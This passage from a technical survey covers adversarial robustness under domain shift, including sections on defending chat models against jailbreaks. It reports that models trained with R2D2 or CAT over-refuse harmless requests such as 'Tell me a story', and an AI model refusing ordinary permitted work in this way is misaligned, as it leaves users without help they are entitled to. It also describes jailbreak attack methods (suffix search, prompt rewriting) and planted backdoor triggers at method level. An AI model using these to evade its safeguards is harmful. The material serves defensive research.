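If perturbations barely change the features of images from the new domain, a classifier with moderate weights will resist attack without any adversarial training of its own. Ali Shafahi and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) by moving a robust ImageNet network to CIFAR. The transferred network was less robust than one trained adversarially on CIFAR from the start, but considerably more accurate on clean images. With very few training images per class, it was both more robust and more accurate. Full fine-tuning removes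 this protection because it changes the feature extractor g. Yamada and Otani found that networks made robust to corruptions on ImageNet lost that robustness when fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

Alhamoud and colleagues measured how much robustness remains in a new domain without retraining. Their tests included CAMELYON17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images, with a different hospital as the unseen domain. The table shows the PGD-trained networks' accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 2/255. The last two columns show this accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that withstand the attack.

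| Dataset | Robust accuracy, source | Robust accuracy, unseen | Correct answers that survive, source | Correct answers that survive, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 82% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 74% | 68% |
| Terra Incognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 74% | 14% |
| CAMELYON17 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 87% | 67% |

Much of a robust model's resistance to perturbations carries over to new domains, since networks with standard training had a robust accuracy below 1% on every unseen domain. On the first three datasets, most of the fall in robust accuracy comes from mistakes on unperturbed images, because the model's correct answers are nearly as hard to overturn as before.

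In the hospital data, by contrast, clean accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 91.4% at the new hospital, but attacks made a third of the correct answers wrong, compared with an eighth at the source hospitals. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss this drop in robustness. Terra Incognita is a clear exception to the general conclusion that robustness carries over. Its unseen domains are new camera locations, and almost none of the robustness carried over to them.

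### Certified robustness and visual similarity

Alhamoud and colleagues also measured certified robustness. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common class appears with probability p, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the ℓ2 norm can change the answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The formula matches the one Ford and colleagues used for the distance from an image to a linear classifier's boundary, but here it gives a guaranteed minimum for any network. A related method covers changes such as rotation, translation and scaling. The networks learned to cope with noise and deformations through data augmentation, so these results concern robustness more broadly than adversarial training.

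On PACS, the average certified radius against pixel changes was about 6% smaller on unseen domains than on the source domains. On the hospital data, the drop was four times as large. A vision transformer had larger certified radii on unseen domains than the ResNet-50 did.

Robustness doesn't always carry over best between domains that look alike. Alhamoud and colleagues measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features on two sets of images. Among the four PACS domains, certified robustness carried over best to photographs, although they were the furthest from the other three, with an FID of 34.3. Against translation, the average certified radius was slightly larger on photographs than on the source domains.

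This shows that FID can mislead, but PACS has only four domains, too few to establish that similarity never matters. Pre-training may also explain the result. The network had already learned from ImageNet photographs, so photographs were hardly new to it, even when the PACS training data contained only paintings, cartoons and sketches.

### Predicting robustness under shift

In tests by Alhamoud and colleagues, TRADES gave higher AutoAttack accuracy than PGD training on both the source and unseen domains of every dataset. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked this kind of link between robustness on the source domain and robustness after a shift on a much larger scale. They evaluated 706 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models under 23 shifts in the images and six types of attack not used in training.

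Li and colleagues found a severe loss of robustness under shift, but also an almost perfect linear relation between robust accuracy on ordinary test images and on shifted ones. Earlier evidence for this relation came from 39 models, all ResNets or wide ResNets, and three shifts on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues argue that their result is more general because their models vary much more in architecture, training method and data augmentation.

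A developer can use a linear relation to predict robustness on a shifted dataset without attacking every model there. Suppose the fitted line for some shift is 0.7 times robust accuracy on the original dataset, minus 5 points. A model with 60% robust accuracy should then have about 37% under the shift, and even a perfect score would correspond to only 65%. Li and colleagues extended such lines and concluded that conventional training methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift. But every shift needs its own line, and fitting one requires labelled shifted data. The relation also covers only accuracy under attack. The corruption tests described earlier suggest that the most robust model isn't necessarily the most accurate one on shifted images when nobody is attacking it.

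### Adapting when the target has no labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation lies between transfer learning and domain generalisation. The developer has labelled source images, such as drawings, and unlabelled target images, such as photographs of the same objects. Standard methods train a network to classify the source images while making its features similar in both domains. A popular method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), adds a second classifier that predicts an image's domain from its features, and trains the features to make that prediction difficult.

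Making the adapted model robust is harder because the inner maximisation needs labels, which the target images lack. The stability penalty in TRADES needs no labels, but it doesn't make the model's predictions correct. The obvious remedy is to adapt a model in the standard way, use it to label the target images, and train adversarially on these pseudo-labels. But when a pseudo-label is wrong, the model learns to give the wrong answer throughout the region around the image.

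### DART

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, combine pseudo-labels with a measure of the distance between the domains. They build on a 2010 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which compares how often two classifiers h and h′ disagree in each domain:

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'}\big|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\big|$$

If two classifiers disagree on 5% of the source images and 40% of the target images, d is at least 0.7. A classifier's target error is at most its source error plus d/2 plus γ, where γ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier achieves.

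The robust version applies these quantities to the worst perturbed copy of the target data, T̃:

$$\text{robust target error}\ \le\ \text{source error}+\sup_{\tilde T}\big[d(S,\tilde T)+2\gamma(S,\tilde T)\big]+\text{sampling error}$$

Finding γ would mean fitting another classifier at every step, so Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues replace it with the current model's own errors:

$$\text{robust target error}\ \le\ 3\times\text{source error}+\sup_{\tilde T}\big[d(S,\tilde T)+2\times\text{error on }\tilde T\big]+\text{sampling error}$$

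This makes the bound easier to compute but much less informative. The worst error on T̃ is the robust target error on the training sample, so the right-hand side contains twice the quantity the bound is meant to limit. The inequality would hold even without d, so it gives no reason to think that bringing the domains closer will help, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

The algorithm has five steps:

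1. Train a model with DANN and use it to label the target images.
2. Draw a batch of source images and a batch of target images.
3. Use PGD to perturb the target images so that they become both easier to tell from source images and harder to classify according to their pseudo-labels.
4. Update the network to lower the source loss, the distance between the domains and the loss on the perturbed target images.
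5. From time to time, estimate the model's accuracy on the target. If it beats the model that supplied the pseudo-labels, use it to produce new ones.

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues tested this on 46 source–target pairs with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. VisDA, in the last column, contains computer renderings and photographs, each used in turn as source and target. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, on the target.

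| Training | Digits | OfficeHome | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 69.9 / 53.4 | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial, source images only | 71.5 / 61.7 | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
| DANN, then adversarial on pseudo-labels | 73.8 / 68.6 | 52.7 / 39.8 | 82.0 / 69.6 | 77.7 / 69.6 |
| DANN, then TRADES on pseudo-labels | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
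| DART, clean source images | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |

Adapting the model to the new domain and then training on pseudo-labels already gives most of the robustness. DART adds five points on digits and one or two on PACS and VisDA. This version of DART doesn't improve robust accuracy on OfficeHome, but a version that also perturbs the source images reaches 41.6%.

Much of the gain on digits seems to come from updating the pseudo-labels. With house numbers as the source and MNIST as the target, TRADES reached 84.7% robust accuracy with fixed pseudo-labels and 96.6% with DART's updated ones, while DART reached 98.2%. The distance term also contributes, since removing it from DART lowered robust accuracy to 90.8%. On two other source-target pairs, removing it lowered robust accuracy by 22 and 3 points.

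The updates also depend on target labels, which are supposed to be unavailable in this problem. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues set aside labelled target images, usually 20% of the total, to tune every method and decide when to refresh the pseudo-labels. For MNIST, that is about 12,800 labelled digits, enough to train an accurate classifier directly. They acknowledge that their results are an upper limit on what the methods can achieve without such labels.

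DART has higher clean accuracy than DANN on digits, PACS and VisDA. Adversarial training may have helped with the domain shift itself, but the pseudo-labels alone could also explain the gain, since the comparison doesn't include a model trained on them without perturbations.

### TAROT

Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, start from a simple justification for pseudo-labels. Let a fixed teacher model label the unperturbed target images. If a perturbation makes the trained model f wrong, then either f disagrees with the teacher on the perturbed image or the teacher was wrong. Hence

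$$\text{robust target error of }f\ \le\ \Pr_T\big[\text{some }\delta\text{ makes }f(x+\delta)\text{ differ from the teacher's label}\big]+\text{teacher's error}$$

If perturbations can make the model f disagree with the teacher on 20% of images, and the teacher is wrong on 30%, the robust error of f is at most 50%. Training on pseudo-labels can reduce only the disagreement, so a poor teacher limits the guarantee. The source images do not correct the teacher's errors.

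To bring the source images in, TAROT uses a robust divergence. For a second model f′, let D_T(f′, f) be the share of target images on which some perturbation makes f disagree with f′'s answer on the clean image, and let D_S(f′, f) be their ordinary rate of disagreement on source images. Then

$$d_{\text{rob}}(f)=\sup_{f'}\big\{D_T(f',f)-D_S(f',f)\big\}$$

The divergence is large if some model agrees with f on the source but not on the perturbed target. In the full theory, a margin loss replaces the count of disagreements. The robust target error is then at most the sum of the source loss, this divergence, and a constant that depends on how well one model can fit both domains without perturbations. With finite data, the bound has another term, which is larger when the model's output changes more quickly near each target image. Yang, Lee and Kim use that term to argue for starting from a robust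 network, and they take theirs from the collection released by Salman and colleagues.

TAROT trains a teacher in the standard way with margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), another adaptation method, then runs PGD on the target images to raise the loss on the teacher's labels. It uses the perturbed images both for adversarial training on those labels and for estimating the divergence. For the estimate, a second output layer serves as f′. TAROT trains this layer to match the main output on source images and differ from it on perturbed target images, while training the shared features to prevent this.

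The baseline below uses the same kind of teacher and the same robust starting point, but trains only on the pseudo-labelled target images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy. Office-31 contains office objects in three domains, and DomainNet is a much larger collection of drawings, paintings and photographs. The VisDA figures here cover only transfer from renderings to photographs.

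| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Adapt, then train on pseudo-labels | TAROT |
|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 16/255 | 88.0 / 83.0 | 89.3 / 83.3 |
| OfficeHome, 16/255 | 66.0 / 44.4 | 68.3 / 46.8 |
| VisDA, 8/255 | 66.7 / 37.8 | 67.1 / 37.8 |
| DomainNet, 4/255 | 28.6 / 19.6 | 35.7 / 22.2 |

The baseline beat three earlier specialised methods on average on Office-31, OfficeHome and VisDA, so a robust starting point and pseudo-labels achieve much by themselves. TAROT's clearest advantage is on DomainNet, where the low accuracies suggest that many pseudo-labels are wrong and that the correct source labels are therefore more valuable. The weight on the source and divergence terms varied from 0.05 on Office-31 to 1 on DomainNet. Yang, Lee and Kim found that the best value differed greatly between tasks, so a developer without target labels would struggle to choose it.

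Yang, Lee and Kim also tested the OfficeHome models on domains that were neither source nor target. In six such tests at a radius of 8/255, TAROT's clean accuracy was three to six points higher than the baseline's, and its robust accuracy was 1.6 points higher on average. They attribute the gains to features that hold across domains. A simpler explanation is that TAROT trains on labelled images from a second domain and the baseline does not. Training the baseline on the source images as well would distinguish between the two explanations.

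Yang, Lee and Kim did not include DART in their comparison, and the published figures can't show whether DART or TAROT is better. On OfficeHome, for example, DART's main results use a perturbation radius of 2/255, while TAROT's use 16/255.

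## Perturbing the internal representations of language and vision-language models

Adversarial training relies on inputs that can change by a small amount, as pixels can. A language model instead takes a sequence of tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "now" and "not". Even replacing one letter can change the correct answer, as when "the patient is now stable" becomes "the patient is not stable", so a set of allowed perturbations that included every one-letter edit would break the assumption that the label stays fixed.

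Searching over text is slow as well. There are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000, and gradients only help pick which ones to try. Researchers avoid both problems by leaving the text unchanged and perturbing the vectors the model computes from it.

### A norm ball inside the network

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Later layers turn the embeddings into hidden activations, which also reflect the surrounding words. Let h be the network up to a chosen layer and g the rest of it. The objective becomes

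$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is called embedding-space adversarial training if h only looks up the embeddings, and latent adversarial training if h includes later layers. AdvBN, described earlier, also perturbs a hidden layer, but it changes only the mean and spread of each channel.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its size relative to the activations. Suppose a layer's activations have length 10 and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix W. Making the activations ten times longer and dividing W by ten leaves the output unchanged, but a perturbation of length 1 now has a tenth of its former effect. In many language models the activations grow with depth, so using the same radius at every layer would allow relatively larger perturbations in early layers than in late ones. A more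 sensible radius is a fixed fraction of the typical activation length at each layer. Even then, training can lower the worst-case loss by enlarging the activations, unless the radius grows with them.

A limit on each token allows a larger total perturbation than the same limit on the whole text. With a limit of 0.1 per token, the combined perturbation of a 100-token prompt can have an L2 norm of 1.

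### FreeLB

Early work on embedding perturbations aimed at better accuracy on ordinary text, with no attacker in mind. *FreeLB* (2019) starts from the observation that adversarial training tends to lower the clean accuracy of image classifiers but had improved the generalisation of language models. Its algorithm changes how the search and the model update fit together:

1. Start from a random perturbation of the embeddings.
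2. Compute the loss there. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation.
3. Store the parameter gradient. Move the perturbation one step along its own gradient, and return it to the ball if it has left.
4. After K rounds, update the parameters once, using the average of the K stored gradients.

FreeLB's update lowers the average loss along the whole search path, whereas PGD training uses only the loss at the endpoint. This resembles training on a batch K times as large, which is why the method is called "Free Large-Batch". Unlike the "free" method described earlier, FreeLB updates the parameters only after the search ends.

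On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are weak evidence about domain shift because most GLUE test data come from the same sources as the training data. In their survey in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) list FreeLB among methods for shifted data and say that it helps in most scenarios, but they give no figures. Yi and colleagues' tests of BERT across data sources are more informative, and most of the gains there were one or two points.

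### Embedding perturbations for chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. In 2024 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a model against adversarial text found by a search over tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced that search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. They capped the movement of each token's embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model.

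Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses two datasets. Each harmful request x comes with a harmful answer y_h and a safe answer y_s, which is always the same short refusal. Each harmless request x_u comes with a useful answer y_u. The search finds the perturbation δ\* that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the model update lowers

$$-\log p\big(y_s\,|\,h(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log p\big(y_h\,|\,h(x)+\delta^*\big)-\log p\big(y_u\,|\,x_u\big)$$

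The first term makes the refusal more likely under perturbation, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. The second term has no lower bound. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lowers the loss by 6.9, although no user would notice the difference. CAT therefore puts a cut-off on each of the first two terms.

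A second version, CAPO, needs no harmless requests. Let G be the log of the factor by which the trained model, under perturbation, has raised the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, compared with the original model without perturbation. CAPO minimises

$$\Big(G-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for G is 2, which means odds about 7.4 times higher. The loss rises again if G exceeds the target, so training doesn't push the model further from the original.

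The saving in computation is large:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to find one perturbation | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per model update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving, which matches the CAPO column. This count slightly overstates the computation saved, because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which usually take about half the computation of backward ones. R2D2's batches were also four times as large, which accounts for part of the difference in seconds.

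### Results on attacks that use real text

Training included no attacks written in text, so such attacks test whether the robustness carries over. Xhonneux and colleagues used three main ones: a search for a suffix that stops the model from refusing, an evolutionary search over readable prompts, and a second language model that keeps rewriting the request. CAT lowered the average success rate on every model. With Zephyr-7B, the rewriting attack succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and on 40% after R2D2. That attack still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT.

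The best result came from CAPO on Phi-3-mini, where none of these attacks succeeded. But the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

The perturbations seem to be responsible for the gain in robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without them, robustness didn't improve. A single gradient step gave about as much robustness as ten, with slightly worse usefulness. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding perturbations and its loss under the suffix attack, and suggest using the first as a substitute for the second because it takes less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size produces with only four models, so I would not rely much on the correlation.

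### Perturbing later layers

Later layers represent meaning more than wording, so a small change there may correspond to many different inputs that a developer has not thought of. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested latent perturbations on vision, language-understanding and text-generation tasks, and report that they can improve robustness to failures without any training examples that trigger them. One such failure is misbehavior set off by a phrase that someone planted in the training data for that purpose. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the method made text generators more likely to forget such triggers, but only in some cases.

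That search was untargeted. It raised the loss on the desired answer without aiming at any particular bad one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) used a targeted search, which moves the activations towards a specific harmful answer, as CAT does with embeddings. The targeted version needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it gives up part of the original aim of guarding against unforeseen failures.

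### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak, so robustness results need to include a measure of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the usual measures of usefulness can miss excessive refusal. Common multiple-choice benchmarks leave out the set conversation format that chat models use, so a model can score well on them and still refuse most requests in an actual conversation.

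The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands. After R2D2 training, Zephyr-7B refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also answered a harmful request when it was phrased politely. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands to measure this. Their own models refused far fewer of them than the R2D2 model did, but the researchers noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing when chatting with them.

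Politeness is a small domain shift, a change of style that no attacker has to search for, yet it defeated a defence that had held up against optimised attacks.

### An independent re-run

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT and tested each with six attacks on 100 harmful requests. They also proposed ER-CAT, which adds to CAT a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. These values measure how much the matrix stretches different directions, so the penalty favours a matrix that stretches all directions about equally.

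In the table, attack success is averaged over the six attacks. The win rate is how often a judge model rated the tested model's answers to ordinary requests above those of an older reference model, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
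| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The robustness held up when other researchers tested more models and attacks, but the loss of usefulness looks much worse than in the original paper. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, even though Fu and Wang had loosened the cut-offs to protect usefulness. The win rate doesn't separate refusals from poor answers, so either could be the main cause of the drop.

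Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off. It clearly does on Vicuna and Llama-2, but on Llama-3.1 the win rate drops by a further 16 points with no gain in robustness. ER-CAT also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, against 0.5 in CAT, which could by itself explain the better answers from Vicuna. The comparison does not include CAT at the lower weight. Changing the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect, which is another reason to doubt that the penalty causes the better trade-off.

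Fu and Wang also describe a 2025 method by Csaba Dékány and colleagues that trains on both perturbed embeddings and jailbreak prompts. It is slower than training on perturbed embeddings alone, but it includes examples that someone could type.

### Does a perturbed embedding correspond to any text?

The ball of allowed perturbations around a prompt's embeddings usually contains only one real text, the prompt itself. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 average lengths apart, which is 14 times the largest radius that Xhonneux and colleagues used. Related words lie closer together, but probably seldom within that radius.

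So a likelier explanation, as with image noise, is that the training makes the model less sensitive in directions that larger changes share. It doesn't work by covering the attacks in advance.

Fu and Wang support this with a theorem about a simplified model, a linear transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε, and the attacker then changes M of the actual inputs by up to ρ. With σᵢ for the singular values of the embedding matrix, the expected error under attack is at most of order

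$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+\text{constant}$$

A larger training radius lowers the first term, so perturbing embeddings can limit the damage from changed inputs. Doubling both ε and every singular value leaves that term unchanged, because only the radius relative to the embeddings matters.

The constant is a serious weakness of the bound. If the embedding matrix stays fixed and ε grows without limit, the formula for the trained model's prediction goes to zero for every input. The first term of the bound then vanishes, and the constant covers the error of a model whose output does not depend on its input, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

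The same problem limits what jailbreak tests can show about ordinary domain shift. The right response to every jailbreak is a refusal, so a model can improve its score by refusing more readily. A model trained on news and then used on legal documents has to give many different correct answers, so a stronger tendency towards one answer won't help. None of these jailbreak studies tested such a shift, and the falling win rates on ordinary requests are a bad sign for how the models would handle one.

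### Image encoders such as CLIP

CLIP is a vision-language model with an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings in the same space. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This works for classes it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Many chat models that accept images use CLIP's image encoder, so making that encoder robust could benefit all of them.

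Here the perturbation goes back to the pixels, and the embedding supplies the loss. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses labels. Let φ be the image encoder, t_k the text embedding for class k, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the model separates similar scores. The training loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\varphi(x+\delta),t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(\varphi(x+\delta),t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

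This is ordinary adversarial training with text embeddings in place of a final layer. Mao and colleagues reported that robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. However, the encoder adapts to the classes in the fine-tuning data and may lose what it had learned about other classes.

FARE, introduced by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and minimises

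$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This loss also limits how far the embedding of the clean image moves from the original, because zero is an allowed perturbation. If the loss on an image is 0.04, its clean embedding has moved by at most 0.2, and no allowed perturbation can move it more than 0.4 from its new position.

One number has to do both jobs, however, and at a large radius the clean embeddings drift a long way early in training. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, therefore made the clean embedding a separate constraint:

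$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ \rho\,\|\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

A small second network sets a penalty weight for each image, and training raises the weight when the image breaks the constraint. With ρ = 0.1, the paper's most common setting, the embedding can turn by at most 18 degrees. Its cosine similarity to a phrase can still change by up to 0.32, which is more than enough to change the label, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that predictions stay the same.

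Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on ImageNet with both methods. The last two columns show averages over 13 other datasets, including ImageNet-R and the sketches.

| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8% | 69.3% | 42.3% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 52.9% | 60.4% | 35.9% | 54.1% | 26.7% |
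| LORE, 2/255 | 55.7% | 63.4% | 39.3% | 57.0% | 29.6% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 44.7% | 30.1% |
| LORE, 4/255 | 50.1% | 55.1% | 33.6% | 50.2% | 35.0% |

Both methods greatly improve accuracy under attack but reduce it almost everywhere else. Relative robustness is negative on ImageNet-R and on sketches in every row, with losses roughly as large as on ImageNet. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 23.0% with LORE at 2/255 and to 18.4% with FARE. On corrupted images, LORE at 2/255 beat the original encoder for a few corruptions, such as JPEG compression, while FARE lost a lot of accuracy. The losses were larger when the training radius was larger.

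The average accuracy under attack also makes the networks trained at 4/255 look more robust than they are. On a two-class set of tissue images, their accuracy is about 50% with or without an attack, the same as a network would get by giving every image the same label.

LORE beats FARE on every average in the table, and the gap widens at larger radii. With a different CLIP encoder, 100 classes and a radius of 8/255, clean accuracy was 70.5% for LORE and 26.5% for FARE. Some of this lead may come from extra training, since LORE updates the encoder five times per batch and both methods ran for the same number of epochs. However, Khodabandeh and colleagues report that LORE often reached a given robust accuracy in less time.

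### What theory can prove in a simple case

Fine-tuning CLIP makes one model robust in the hope that the robustness will carry over to new tasks. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves that it can in a simplified setting. The model learns in context, using labelled examples in its prompt to classify a new input without changing its parameters. The attacker perturbs only the new input, by up to R in the ℓ2 norm.

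Every task has the same structure. An input with label y = ±1 is x = yUa, where a comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The rotation U differs from task to task. The best possible robust classifier, before rotation, has the weights

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \text{with }\tau\text{ chosen so that }\ \tau\,\|w\|_2=R$$

Kumano shows that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially trained on T tasks with N examples each, comes within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible robust error on a new task. Standard training leaves a gap no matter how many tasks and examples there are, except in special cases, such as when all features have the same variance.

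A two-feature example shows where the gap comes from. The first feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2. They are equally informative, but the second is five times smaller. With R = 0.5, τ is about 0.86. The last two columns give clean accuracy when one feature no longer predicts the label in the new input but still predicts it in the prompt's examples.

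| Weights | Clean | Attacked | First feature fails | Second feature fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: (1, 5) | 92.1% | 34.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Robust: (0.54, 0.22) | 86.0% | 70.5% | 53.3% | 84.0% |

As in the earlier linear examples, the robust classifier relies on the larger feature. This doubles accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on clean data by six points. Under a domain shift, relying on the larger feature helps if the smaller one becomes unreliable but does considerable harm if the larger one does, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between these cases.

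The new tasks in the theorem are also new only in a narrow sense. A rotation maps the ℓ2 ball onto itself and leaves μ and Σ unchanged, so the same recipe is optimal for every task. Kumano acknowledges this restriction and leaves tasks with different means or covariances to later work. Robust prediction also requires more examples. In one comparison, standard prediction needs one example to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with √d, where d is the number of features.

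Kumano also trained six-layer transformers, which used ordinary attention, on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes not used in training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.
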